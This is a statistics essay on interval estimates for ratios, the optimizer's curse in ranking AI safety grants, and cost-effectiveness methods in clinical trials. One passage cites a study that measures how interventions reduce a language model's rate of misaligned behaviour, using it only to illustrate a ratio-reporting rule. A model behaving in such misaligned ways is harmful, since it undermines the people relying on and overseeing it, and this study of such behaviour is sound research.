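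Dufour (1997), in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models*, showed that methods that always return finite intervals for a ratio have a true confidence level of zero. That level is the worst case across possible true values. Such a method may do well when the effect is large, but for any coverage above zero, there are true values at which it does worse. Dufour adds that correcting the standard errors doesn't help, and neither does the bootstrap if its intervals are always finite. Assuming that the effect is not exactly zero doesn't help either, since it may still be arbitrarily close to zero.

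A bigger sample makes the problem rarer for any particular true effect but can't eliminate it. Hwang and Liu (1992) show in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions* that, for models with explanatory variables measured with error, finite confidence sets have a minimum coverage of zero at any fixed sample size, however large.

Rare events cause a related failure, in which the interval becomes too narrow. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026), a paper on a method economists use to infer behaviour from how people cluster at a threshold, shows that a conventional interval for the method's ratio can't maintain its coverage when events are rare. If the sample contains none of these events, the estimate and its estimated variance are both zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point when the data are least informative.

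### Reporting only the bounded intervals

Unbounded confidence sets are unpopular, and their stated confidence level can be too low. Schweder and Hjort (2002), in *Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors*, cite a study of how much weight an index of monetary conditions should give interest rates relative to exchange rates. The weight could not be negative, so the 95% interval for Norway, which ran from zero to infinity, covered every possible value. Schweder and Hjort call this embarrassing, because such an interval deserves 100% confidence. Franz reports that Tsao and Hwang suggest stating the confidence as 100% when the set excludes nothing and as 95% otherwise.

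Publishing the ratio only when its interval is bounded can invalidate the 95% coverage, which is an average over all samples, including those that produce unbounded sets. Franz notes that if researchers drop those sets, the coverage of the remaining intervals can be arbitrarily low.

Suppose the program with a standard error of 1.5 has a true effect of 0.1 units, so that it costs $10 million per unit. The Fieller set is bounded only if the estimated effect is above 2.94 or below −2.94 units, which happens in about 5% of samples. Only about 8% of those bounded intervals contain the true cost. An estimate of 3.5 units, for example, gives an interval that ends at $1.8 million per unit. In about two-fifths of the bounded cases, the estimated effect is negative and the program looks harmful. If a literature reported only the bounded intervals, more than nine in ten of them would miss the true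 cost, even though every paper had used a correct formula.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which measures how far various interventions reduce a language model's rate of misaligned behaviour, uses a rule of this kind. It reports a ratio only if the interval for the denominator excludes zero, and otherwise states that the reference is unusable. Announcing the omission is much better than dropping the result silently. The rule also requires each published ratio to appear with its denominator, which stops a large percentage reduction from a tiny baseline from looking impressive. However, the intervals reported under this rule no longer have their stated coverage, unless the denominators are so far from zero that they would almost always pass the test. One of the paper's intervals also collapses in the way described above, running from 100% to 100% because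 the intervention left no misaligned behaviour in the sample.

*Gas-surface scattering and collisional feedback in rarefied hypersonic flow* (2026), a physics paper, checks its delta-method intervals against Fieller sets and keeps the full set even when the data can't distinguish the denominator from zero.

### A known minimum effect

The impossibility theorem assumes that the effect can be arbitrarily close to zero. Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2019), in *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations*, studied the case where the analyst knows a positive minimum for the denominator's mean and limits on how widely the data vary. They looked for guarantees that hold at a finite sample size, not only as the sample grows without limit.

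With suitable assumptions about the denominator, finite confidence intervals for a ratio are possible, but only up to a critical confidence level. Researchers could not calculate that level exactly, but they found lower and upper bounds for it. Finite intervals exist for any confidence level below 1 − 2CV², where CV is the coefficient of variation of the denominator's sample mean at the worst values the assumptions allow. Above a second, higher threshold, no interval built around the estimated ratio can achieve its stated confidence level, because the denominator's sample mean is too likely to be exactly zero.

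Suppose a treatment helps one patient in 100, and the ratio's denominator is the number of patients helped. In a sample of 100 patients, there is a 37% chance that nobody benefits, which leaves the ratio undefined, so no such interval can guarantee more than 63% coverage. With 1,000 patients, the formula guarantees a finite interval at levels up to about 80%, and reaching 95% takes about 4,000 patients. The limit disappears if every observation, not just the mean, exceeds a known positive number.

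Derumigny and colleagues turn the 2CV² formula into a rule of thumb for when to trust the delta method. For a 95% interval, the denominator must be at least 6.3 standard errors from zero, which is much stricter than the 1.96 needed for a bounded Fieller set. Their simulations roughly match this threshold. When the true mean was a hundredth of the standard deviation of a single observation, the delta method needed more than 300,000 observations to come close to 95% coverage, and the mean was then about 5.5 standard errors from zero. The program with an effect of 2 and a standard error of 0.5 has a CV of 0.25, so the rule supports the delta method only up to 87.5% confidence. If the standard error is 1.5, the rule doesn't support the delta method at any confidence level.

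### When the distribution is a judgment

Most AI safety estimates aren't based on samples. A funder who believes that a grant's effect has a mean of 2 units and a standard deviation of 1.5 is describing an opinion, and there are no repeated samples in which an interval could contain the true ratio 95% of the time. Coverage therefore has no meaning here, and the Gleser-Hwang theorem doesn't apply. The funder could put 2 and 1.5 into Fieller's formula, but the result would not have the formula's usual coverage guarantee.

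A person with a probability distribution can instead state a credible interval, which contains 95% of their own probability. This can be finite where no valid confidence interval is. Moss finds that in a model of publication bias (the tendency of journals to favour significant results), every confidence set for the average effect is sometimes infinite, but well-behaved credible sets are easy to obtain. They are finite because the analyst assumes in advance that enormous effects are implausible. That assumption is reasonable in Moss's setting, where researchers have long experience of typical effect sizes, but AI safety funders have little comparable experience.

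Fieller's set and a credible interval also describe different things. Fieller's set is for the ratio of means, which is unknown because the means are unknown. For the funder with a judged distribution, that ratio is fixed at $1 million ÷ 2, or $500,000 per unit. The funder's credible interval for cost per unit describes how the grant might turn out.

The problem of dividing by a number near zero does carry over. Suppose the funder's distribution is normal and the cost is exactly $1 million. The chance of harm is about 9%. The middle 95% of the distribution of cost per unit runs from about −$3.9 million to $4.8 million, which looks like an ordinary interval. But the 5% of outcomes it leaves out are those in which the grant does almost nothing, with effects between −0.26 and 0.21 units. Serious harm falls well inside the interval. An effect of −1 unit gives −$1 million per unit, which looks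 less extreme than the −$3.9 million per unit from an effect of −0.26 units.

Possible harm can make the grant look cheaper. Harmful outcomes have a negative cost per unit, so sorting outcomes from cheapest to most expensive puts them ahead of even the greatest successes. In this example, they pull the median cost down to about $426,000 per unit, although the cost divided by the median effect is $500,000. The two figures are guaranteed to match only if the effect can't be negative.

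Value per dollar avoids these problems. Under the same distribution, its central 95% interval runs from −0.94 to 4.94 units per $1 million, with harm at the bottom, failure near zero and success at the top. Adding a 30% chance of no effect would leave this interval finite. If harm is impossible, the same change would make the upper end of the central 95% interval for cost per unit infinite.

Many analysts avoid the question by choosing a distribution that can't reach zero, such as the lognormal. NunoSempere's estimate for technical AI safety research, which counts only positive effects, is one example. Cost per unit then has a finite interval at any level below 100%, for much the same reason that Derumigny and colleagues get finite intervals from a known minimum effect. But the interval's upper end, like the mean of ratios, depends on how much probability the analyst gave to effects just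 above zero, and there is rarely evidence to settle that.

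## Why the best-looking option disappoints

Funders usually compare several projects by estimated value per dollar and give to the one with the highest figure. Choosing this way introduces an error even if every estimate is right on average, because a project usually ranks first partly on merit and partly because its estimate happened to be too high. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Statisticians often call it the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

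### The proof and the size of the effect

An estimate is unbiased if its errors average zero for any given true value. Smith and Winkler proved that even when all the estimates are unbiased, the highest one tends to overstate its option's true value. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a proof that needs almost no mathematics.

Even if each option's estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated. Its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large as the best option's error. The best option's error averages zero, because which option is best doesn't depend on the estimates. The top-ranked option's error must therefore average zero or more, and the average is above zero whenever noise sometimes puts a worse option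 on top.

Smith and Winkler calculated how much the highest estimate overstates an option's value when all the options are equally good and their errors are independent, normal and equally large. The average overstatement is 0.56 standard errors with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. With thirty options it is about two, according to a textbook that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

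Errors in estimates as uncertain as those for AI safety are easier to measure on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a factor of ten. If three projects are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of one order of magnitude, the project with the highest estimate looks about 7 times better than it is. With ten projects, it looks about 35 times better (10 to the power of 1.54).

Real differences between the options reduce the bias, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported, because a simulation error made some of its figures too small (Smith and Winkler 2007, a correction). With three options whose true values are one standard error apart, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 standard errors, rather than the 0.22 first reported, and the winner is the best option 73% of the time. At three standard errors apart, the bias falls to 0.07. If the standard error is an order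 of magnitude, projects one standard error apart are each ten times better than the next, and the winner still looks about 3.5 times better than it is.

Errors that all the options share don't contribute to the bias from picking the highest estimate. If a funder uses the same probability of catastrophe for every AI safety project and it is three times too high, every estimate will be too high by that factor and the ranking won't change. The funder will still be disappointed because of the shared error. A correction that treats all the errors as independent would subtract too much for selection and leave the shared error uncorrected.

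### Shrinking an estimate toward a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution for what the funder believed about such projects before seeing the estimate. The result is a posterior distribution, which describes what the funder should believe afterwards.

The calculation is short when both the prior and the errors follow bell curves. Let t be the true value, on whatever scale the funder uses. The prior has mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate x is t plus an error with standard deviation s. The posterior density of t is proportional to the prior density multiplied by the likelihood of the estimate:

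exp(−(t − m)²/2τ²) × exp(−(x − t)²/2s²)

Adding the exponents and completing the square gives another bell curve, with

mean = m + w(x − m), where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

variance = w × s²

The funder should start from the prior and move a fraction w of the way to the estimate. This weight is close to 1 when the estimate's error is small compared with the real differences between projects, and close to 0 when the error is much larger than those differences. Statisticians call pulling an estimate toward the prior in this way shrinkage.

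Posterior means don't suffer from the optimizer's curse if the prior and the error sizes are correct. A posterior mean is the average true value of a project over all the situations in which the funder would have seen the same estimates. The funder chooses based only on those estimates, so knowing which project was chosen adds no information about the true values.

### Two projects on a logarithmic scale

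In an invented example, a funder believes that projects differ with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. The funder estimates project A at 3 times the prior median, with an error of 0.2 orders of magnitude, and project B at 30 times, with an error of 1.0.

For A, the weight is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. The logarithm of 3 is 0.477, which shrinks to 0.411, and converting back gives a posterior median of about 2.6 times the prior median. For B, the weight is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 0.2. The logarithm of 30 is 1.477, which shrinks to 0.295 and gives a posterior median of about 2.0 times the prior median. B's tenfold lead has disappeared, and A is now slightly ahead.

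The order is reversed for the posterior means. For a lognormal distribution whose logarithm to base 10 has variance v, the mean is the median multiplied by 10 to the power of 1.15v. A's variance of 0.034 gives it a mean of 2.8, and B's variance of 0.2 gives it a mean of 3.4. A has about a 60% chance of being the better project, but B is more likely to be far better than expected.

A funder who wants the largest expected benefit should compare means, and B has the higher mean. But about 29% of that mean comes from a 6% chance that B is worth more than ten times the prior median. If no project could be worth that much, B's mean would fall to about 2.5 times the prior median, and A would lead again. A project the funder knows nothing about has a mean of 1.9 times the prior median, so B's high estimate has less than doubled its expected value.

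The result also depends on how widely the funder thinks projects differ.

| Prior spread, orders of magnitude | A, median | B, median | A, mean | B, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 1.0 | 2.9 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 21 |

A does better on both measures when the spread is 0.3, and B does better on both when it is 1.0. Nobody has measured this spread for AI safety projects, and any value in the table would be defensible.

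### When the curse changes the choice

If every estimate is equally noisy and the same prior applies to all the projects, shrinkage does not change the ranking, because it moves every estimate toward the same point by the same fraction. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated 30 charitable programs whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars and whose errors had a standard deviation of 50. The program with the highest estimate was typically overestimated by about 50 lives per million dollars, or 25% of its true value, but it was the best program slightly more than half the time. Multiplying every estimate by 0.8 corrects the overestimate without changing which program is chosen.

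The overstatement still matters when a funder compares the winner with something outside the list, such as a malaria charity with much stronger evidence. A funding bar causes similar overstatement, because projects whose estimates are too high by chance are more likely to clear it. Noah Haber criticised GiveWell's models on these grounds.

When some estimates are noisier than others, the noise can change which program looks best. In titotal's second simulation, half the programs were "speculative", with errors of 200 lives instead of 50. Their true effects had the same distribution as those of the other programs. A speculative program had the highest estimate in 93% of runs, and choosing it over the best-looking well-evidenced program was a mistake about 70% of the time. Ignoring the speculative programs saved nearly twice as many lives as always choosing the speculative program with the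 highest estimate.

The shrinkage formula explains the difference. On average, the highest of 15 well-evidenced estimates is about 194 lives, of which 80%, or 155 lives, is real. The highest of 15 speculative estimates is about 388 lives, but only 20% of that, or 78 lives, is real. When titotal applied the 80% and 20% weights before ranking, the procedure picked a well-evidenced program 90% of the time and made the better choice in 75% of runs.

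A commenter on Muehlhauser's post made the same point with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and has an exact label. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of them is 60. Someone who picks the box marked 60 gets 45 coins instead of 50.

These examples depend heavily on the assumption that the true value of the speculative options varies no more than that of the others. If the true effects of titotal's speculative programs had also been four times as spread out, their weight would have been 0.8 as well, and the funder would usually have been right to choose one. People who favour AI safety over better-evidenced causes often believe something like this, that a few projects could matter enormously. The optimizer's curse doesn't refute that belief, but high estimates are weak evidence for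 it when they are very noisy.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The weights above also assume that the funder knows how noisy each estimate is. When the noise varies by an unknown amount, a very high estimate may be a sign of error. *A normative theory of luck*, a review of research on chance and success, describes a model by Denrell and Liu (2012) in which exceptional success can be a sign of lower merit. The most successful people in the model tend to come from settings where early success makes later success more likely, so early luck can outweigh merit. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) reports a related effect where performance is simply skill plus noise. As selection continues, the average skill of the survivors can rise and then fall.

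A small change to the example of A and B produces the same pattern. Suppose 90% of estimates have an error of 0.2 orders of magnitude, but the other 10% have an error of 2 because they contain a serious mistake. The funder can judge which kind an estimate is only by how surprising it is. The prior spread is still 0.5. Averaging over the two possibilities on the logarithmic scale and converting back gives these results, in multiples of the prior median.

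| Estimate | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After shrinkage | 2.5 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

A project estimated at 10 times the prior median is a better prospect than one estimated at 100 times, because the second estimate almost certainly contains a serious mistake. Ranking projects by their raw estimates would put them in nearly the wrong order.

The opposite happens when true values have the heavier tail. If true values follow a power law, in which very large values are rare but not vanishingly so, and the errors are lognormal, a funder should divide all high estimates by the same factor. With a power-law exponent of 1.5 and an error of 0.5 orders of magnitude, dividing by about 7 gives the posterior median, whether the estimate is 100 or 10,000 times the smallest possible value. The option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, and the curse affects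 only how much value the funder should expect from it.

It isn't clear which case describes AI safety. The value of projects could easily follow a power law, since a single research result might influence every leading developer. But the estimates come from multiplying several guesses, and some are based on a mistaken account of how the project would help, which can make them wrong by a factor of 1,000.

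### Estimating a winner's value after choosing it

Statisticians have recently worked on a narrower version of the problem, which is estimating how good the winner of an experiment comparing several treatments really is. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates three quantities that earlier work often conflated. The first is how far the winner's estimated value exceeds its own true value. The second is how far that estimate exceeds the true value of the best treatment. The third is regret, the value lost by not choosing the best treatment, which equals the first minus the second.

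They simulated experiments with effects of various sizes and found that no method was best for everything. Cross-fitting chooses the winner with one part of the data and measures it with another. It gave the least biased estimate of the winner when the treatments were similar, but the uncorrected averages did better when the treatments differed a lot. The uncorrected averages were also best for minimizing regret, since regret depends only on which treatment wins. That fits the rule for equal noise, because the treatments in their model are all equally noisy.

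Confidence intervals need a correction too, since an ordinary 95% interval around a winner can miss the true value far more than 5% of the time. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) compares four kinds of interval that contain the true value in 95% of the cases in which a given option wins. One of them excludes any possible true value that would make the observed estimate surprisingly high or low for a winner. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) add some randomness to the selection step. Their method picks winners almost as good as the usual ones and gives shorter intervals than existing methods.

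All of this work depends on researchers being able to estimate the size of the errors from data. A funder with one guess per project can't use the formulas, but could imitate cross-fitting by having one team rank the proposals and a second team estimate the winner's value without seeing the first team's figures. The second estimate would avoid the first team's lucky errors, but not any mistakes that both teams made.

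### Karnofsky's case against literal expected values

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, brought shrinkage into the debate about charity in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He objected to donors who multiply several rough guesses and give wherever the product is highest. Such donors have no reason to prefer a careful estimate to a careless one, and charities that want their money have no reason to publish details that might lower the estimate.

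Karnofsky's simplest example compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The website BeerAdvocate dealt with the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, 3.66, to each beer's real ones. Applied to the restaurants, that formula gives 3.97 for the first and 4.70 for the second. But the choice of ten was arbitrary, and Karnofsky recalled that the rankings changed dramatically when the site switched from a larger number to ten.

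Karnofsky then applies the formula to Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people if refused. If the threatened harm is large enough, a literal expected-value calculation favors paying, even for someone who is 99.99% sure the threat is empty. Karnofsky assumes a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of X whose error also has a standard deviation of X. The weight on the estimate is then 1 ÷ (1 + X²), and the posterior mean is X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 after shrinkage, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so larger claims deserve less attention. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for the post.

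Toby Ord, a philosopher at the donor group Giving What We Can, agreed in the comments that donors should adjust estimates toward a prior, but thought a normal or lognormal prior was wrong for cases like the mugging. Karnofsky answered that most of the post's arguments didn't depend on the shape of the prior. This is largely right for the mugging, because if the error is normal and as large as the claim, any prior with a mean of zero gives a posterior mean that approaches zero as the claim grows.

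The assumption about the error matters much more. Project B's estimate has an error of one order of magnitude. If the error stayed that size however large the estimate was, a tenfold larger estimate would still raise B's posterior median, by a factor of about 1.6. A funder who wants to dismiss an AI safety estimate because it is enormous therefore has to argue that enormous estimates are less reliable. That is often plausible, but it doesn't follow from Bayes' rule alone.

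Ord also objected that the post treated two questions as one: whether to maximize expected value and how to calculate it. Amodei replied that the second question is just as important, since explicit calculations can mislead even people who have the right goal. Another commenter, Jonah S., thought intuition had a worse problem, because the value of charitable projects may vary by many orders of magnitude while people's feelings about them don't. Jonah S. therefore thought explicit numbers should be especially useful for choosing between efforts to reduce global catastrophic risks. Amodei doubted this, because the proposed threats were too poorly understood for a detailed model to add much.

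Karnofsky concluded that donors can seldom write down a sensible prior, and do better to rely on intuition and say so openly. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* goes further and rejects the idea that a funder can adjust one probability for every doubt and then simply act on the result. It recommends "cluster thinking", in which the funder weighs several separate lines of argument and is more hesitant to act on those whose reasoning is less certain.

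### Chris Smith's objection about missing priors

Chris Smith, who had been GiveWell's lead analyst for its main cost-effectiveness models, thought that even Karnofsky had conceded too much to Bayesian methods. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), Smith accepts that shrinkage works for organizations with long records of both predicted and measured results. Most charities lack such records, and for novel causes nobody has had the chance to collect them. A "wrong-way reduction" solves a hard problem neatly but depends on something people usually lack, which in this case is the prior.

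Chris Smith calls the probabilities in such estimates "hazy". Someone estimating the chance that whole-brain emulation (a working computer copy of a brain) will be developed within a lifetime might first think of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settle on 1 in 1,000. Treating that figure like the odds of a coin toss gives a false impression of knowledge. Smith argues that Karnofsky's appeal to intuition doesn't help either. Someone who had a prior distribution could draw it and do the calculation, so anyone who can't do the calculation is using ordinary critical judgment and shouldn't call it Bayesian.

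One reply is that ranking projects by their raw estimates also assumes a prior, and an implausible one, in which a project a billion times better than average is as likely as an ordinary one. Even a poor prior can be much better than that. If ten projects have a true spread of 0.5 orders of magnitude and their estimates have errors of 1.0 orders of magnitude, the top-ranked project's raw estimate is about 24 times too high. Shrinking it with a prior twice as wide as the true spread leaves it about 3.3 times too high, and using a prior half as wide as the true spread makes it too low by a factor of about 1.7.

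This reply works better for setting expectations than for choosing between projects of different kinds. The estimate for B has a weight of only 0.2, so 80% of B's adjusted value, on the logarithmic scale, comes from the prior. If the funder thought typical projects were three times better than in the original example but kept both estimates the same, A's posterior median would rise from 2.6 to 3.0, while B's would rise from 2.0 to 4.8 and overtake A's. Two reasonable people could easily disagree by a factor of three about the value of a typical AI safety project. Chris Smith is right on this point, because the calculation can't settle a disagreement that is mostly about the prior.

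Another reply is that a funder with enough estimates can derive a prior from them. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman recalls that, a year after Smith and Winkler's article, he published one that overlapped heavily with it. Both articles used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the options as draws from a common population and uses the options themselves to estimate what that population is like. If the errors are independent, the variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors, so a funder who knows the error variance can subtract it to find the variance of the true values.

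Shrinking estimates toward a prior works well for companies that run thousands of similar experiments. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) describe a method at Meta that shrinks the results of online experiments using priors based on data. They warn that Bayesian results are sensitive to the prior, arguably even more so after selection, and let the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments to limit this sensitivity. A 2026 version of the paper tests the method on simulated data that break its assumptions.

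AI safety funders have to guess the size of the error in their estimates, and subtracting the error variance from the observed variance magnifies any mistake in that guess. Suppose a set of estimates has a standard deviation of 1.12 orders of magnitude. If the standard deviation of the error is 1.0, the standard deviation of the true values is 0.5, and each estimate gets a weight of 0.2. If the error is 10% smaller, the weight rises to 0.35 and the estimates are moderately informative. If it is 10% larger, the weight falls to 0.03 and they are almost worthless.

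Chris Smith recommends two alternatives to a formula: favouring projects that look good under several different models, and funding work with early, measurable results that can test the models' predictions. As titotal points out, the optimizer's curse still applies to any ranking, including one based on gut feeling. But both suggestions can reduce the error in the estimates. If four independent analyses of project B averaged 30 times the prior median, their combined error would be 0.5 orders of magnitude instead of 1.0, and B's posterior median would rise from 2.0 to 5.5, well ahead of A. The increase should be much smaller if all four analyses relied on the same guess about how much research reduces AI risk.

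## Simulated clinical trials and the move from ratios to net benefit

Unlike AI safety funders, health economists can measure the size of their errors, because a clinical trial records costs and effects for many patients. In the 1990s they also began testing their interval methods on simulated trials. The researcher chooses the true costs and effects of two treatments, and a computer uses them to simulate hundreds or thousands of trials. Each trial produces an estimate and an interval. Because the researcher set the true ratio, they can find a method's coverage by counting the intervals that contain it.

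### Why the sign of a ratio is ambiguous

The ratio in these experiments is the ICER, Δc ÷ Δe, where Δc is the new treatment's extra average cost and Δe is its extra average effect. Health economists plot Δc against Δe on the cost-effectiveness plane, where the ICER is a slope. The same ICER can come from two of the plane's four quarters.

| Effect | Cost | ICER | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Higher | Positive | Worth adopting if the ICER is below the payer's price per unit |
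| Better | Lower | Negative | Clear win |
| Worse | Higher | Negative | Clear loss |
| Worse | Lower | Positive | Worth adopting if the ICER is above the payer's price per unit |

A drug that adds a year of life and saves $2,000 has an ICER of −$2,000 per year, and so does a drug that takes away a year of life and costs $2,000 more. Positive ratios are also ambiguous. An ICER of $20,000 per year can be the cost of each year gained, which a payer wants to be low, or the saving for each year given up, which a payer wants to be high.

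The size of a negative ICER is no more informative than its sign. In a chapter of *Statistical Methods for Cost-Effectiveness Research* (Briggs, 2003), the statistician Andrew Willan compares three imaginary treatments with standard care. The first adds two years of life and saves $2,000. The second adds four years and saves $4,000, which is plainly better, but both have an ICER of −$1,000 per year. The third adds four years and saves $2,000. It is also better than the first, but its ICER of −$500 per year is higher and so looks worse. Willan concludes that a confidence interval over such values means little, because they don't run in order from better to worse.

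This happened in a real trial that Willan analyzed. Doctors gave 161 patients with end-stage prostate cancer either prednisone alone or prednisone with mitoxantrone. Adding mitoxantrone gained about 13 quality-adjusted weeks of life and saved about 1,700 Canadian dollars per patient. The ICER was −$134 per week, and a reader who saw only that figure could not tell whether the drug improved health and saved money or worsened health and cost more.

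### Which methods kept their coverage

*Confidence intervals for cost-effectiveness ratios* (Willan and O'Brien, 1996) applied Fieller's method to trials with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the patient survived. Other researchers soon compared Fieller's method with the delta method, the box method and the bootstrap. The box method takes separate intervals for cost and effect and divides the extremes of one by the extremes of the other. The bootstrap, in its simplest form, reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the ratios from the resampled data.

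Polsky and colleagues tested all four methods in 1997 on simulated trials in which the new treatment cut mortality by ten percentage points. They varied the distribution of costs and the correlation between costs and effects. Fieller's method and the bootstrap had the most accurate coverage. When the delta method's symmetric intervals missed the true ratio, the upper limit was usually too low. This error makes a treatment look more certain to be good value than it is.

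In *Constructing confidence intervals for cost-effectiveness ratios*, Briggs, Mooney and Wonderling (1999) argued that a single experiment is valid only for its own circumstances, so they ran a series of experiments that varied the sample size, the coefficients of variation of cost and effect, and the covariance between the two. The box method did poorly, and so did every method that assumes the estimated ratio follows a bell curve.

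The most revealing experiment moved the true effect toward zero. *Problems with Interval Estimates of the Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratio* (Heitjan, Moskowitz and Whang, 1999) simulated 400 trials for each of several combinations of cost and effect, with 50 patients in each arm. Heitjan's chapter in Briggs's book gives the percentage of intervals that contained the true ratio; the target for every method was 95%.

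| True effect | Delta | Fieller | Bootstrap, normal | Bootstrap, percentile | Bootstrap, bias-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furthest from zero | 95 | 94 | 95 | 92 | 90 |
| | 92 | 96 | 95 | 97 | 95 |
| | 86 | 96 | 94 | 96 | 76 |
| | 74 | 96 | 94 | 96 | 64 |
| Nearest to zero | 56 | 96 | 91 | 86 | 52 |

The simulation error in these figures is at most 2.5 percentage points, too small to explain the declines. Only Fieller's method kept its coverage throughout. The bias-corrected bootstrap, which adds an adjustment meant to improve on the simpler versions, did worst of all near zero.

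The bootstrap has trouble because the ratio jumps from a huge positive number to a huge negative one as the effect crosses zero. When resamples are sorted by ratio, two with nearly the same patients can be at opposite ends of the list, and a clear win can be next to a clear loss. Heitjan and colleagues tried a more sensible sorting order. They call it a partial solution.

Severens, De Boo and Konst (1999), in *Uncertainty of Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios*, simulated 10,000 trials using data from one real trial and compared Fieller's method with three kinds of bootstrap. When the difference in effect was significant, all four methods gave similar results and Fieller's did best. When the difference was close to zero, they judged all four unsatisfactory. They still recommended Fieller's method, partly because it is easier to compute.

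### What an unbounded set can tell a payer

In *Revisiting methods for calculating confidence region for ICERs*, Siani, de Peretti and Moatti defend Fieller's method in the region where Severens and colleagues found it inadequate. They argue that earlier studies made the bootstrap look as good as Fieller's method because the tests were too easy and too imprecise. Polsky and colleagues used 500 simulated trials for each population, and Briggs and colleagues used 1,000. With 500 trials, a method whose true coverage is 95% could easily score 93% or 97%. In both studies, the effect's coefficient of variation never exceeded 0.44, so the effect was always at least 2.3 standard errors from zero. Both studies also averaged their results over several populations, which could hide a bad result in one of them.

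Siani and colleagues based their own simulations on a French trial of high-dose chemotherapy in 300 women with breast cancer. The treatment cost about 83,000 francs more than the conventional one and added 3.77 months without relapse, or about 22,000 francs per month. The effect was about 2.2 standard errors from zero. In 10,000 simulated trials, Fieller's method covered the true ratio 95.0% of the time, the percentile bootstrap 97.3% and a bias-corrected bootstrap 92.0%. A bootstrap that divides each resampled ratio by its estimated standard error covered it only 74% of the time, in 1,000 trials. When the researchers set the cost difference close to zero as well, Fieller's coverage was 95.2%.

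Coverage doesn't settle the disagreement, because a method can cover the true value by returning a set with no upper limit. When the true effect is 2.2 standard errors from zero, the estimated effect is not statistically significant in about four trials out of ten, and each of those trials gives an unbounded Fieller set. These sets are of little use to a reader who wants a range for the cost per unit.

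Some reports of poor coverage seem to come from counting these unbounded sets as failures. Galeone, Pollastri and Reina report in *New perspective on parametric confidence intervals for the cost-effectiveness ratio* that Fieller's 90% intervals covered the truth in only 39% of simulated trials with 25 patients per group. The true effect in that experiment was 1.5 standard errors from zero, so only about 44% of the trials would have given a bounded interval. Counting every unbounded set as a miss would reduce coverage to roughly 39%. Galeone and colleagues propose a method that always gives bounded intervals and achieved 93% coverage in the same trials. By Dufour's theorem, however, its coverage must fail for some smaller true effect.

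Siani and colleagues defend unbounded sets by arguing that a payer needs to know only whether the treatment is worth its price, and an unbounded set can answer that without giving a range. On the plane, the payer's price per unit is the slope of a line through the origin, and Fieller's set is a wedge of such lines. The data favour one of the treatments if the price line lies outside the wedge, but not if it lies inside.

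When the earlier program's effect had a standard error of 1.5, the Fieller set contained every cost per unit above $196,000 or below −$1.06 million. A funder willing to pay $100,000 per unit can confidently reject the program, because $100,000 is outside the set. A funder willing to pay $500,000 or even $5 million can't tell whether the program is worth funding. No price is high enough for a funder to accept the program with confidence, because the data don't rule out that it does nothing.

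When the set is the whole line, the result is inconclusive at every price. Siani and colleagues prove that this happens only when a joint test can't distinguish the cost and effect differences from zero, even at a lenient significance level of about 15%. They suggest studying more patients or accepting a lower confidence level. They are right that the method stays valid near zero and still informs a decision. But Severens and colleagues also have a point, because the set helps only a reader who has a price to compare it with, and the ratio then adds little to the decision.

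### Net benefit

The field's main answer was to include the price in the calculation from the start. Stinnett and Mullahy proposed this change in *Net Health Benefits* (1998) because they thought confidence intervals for ratios were the wrong tool in many situations, not just hard to construct.

Their measure follows from the rules in the table of verdicts. Let λ be the price the payer will accept per unit of effect. If the new treatment is more effective, the payer should adopt it when Δc ÷ Δe is less than λ. Multiplying both sides by Δe gives Δc < λΔe. If the new treatment is less effective, the payer should adopt it when Δc ÷ Δe is more than λ. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality, so this also becomes Δc < λΔe. The two rules turn out to be the same rule, which is to adopt the treatment when

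net benefit = λΔe − Δc

is greater than zero. The rule still works when the effect is exactly zero. The ICER is then undefined, but the net benefit is just −Δc, and the payer should choose the cheaper treatment.

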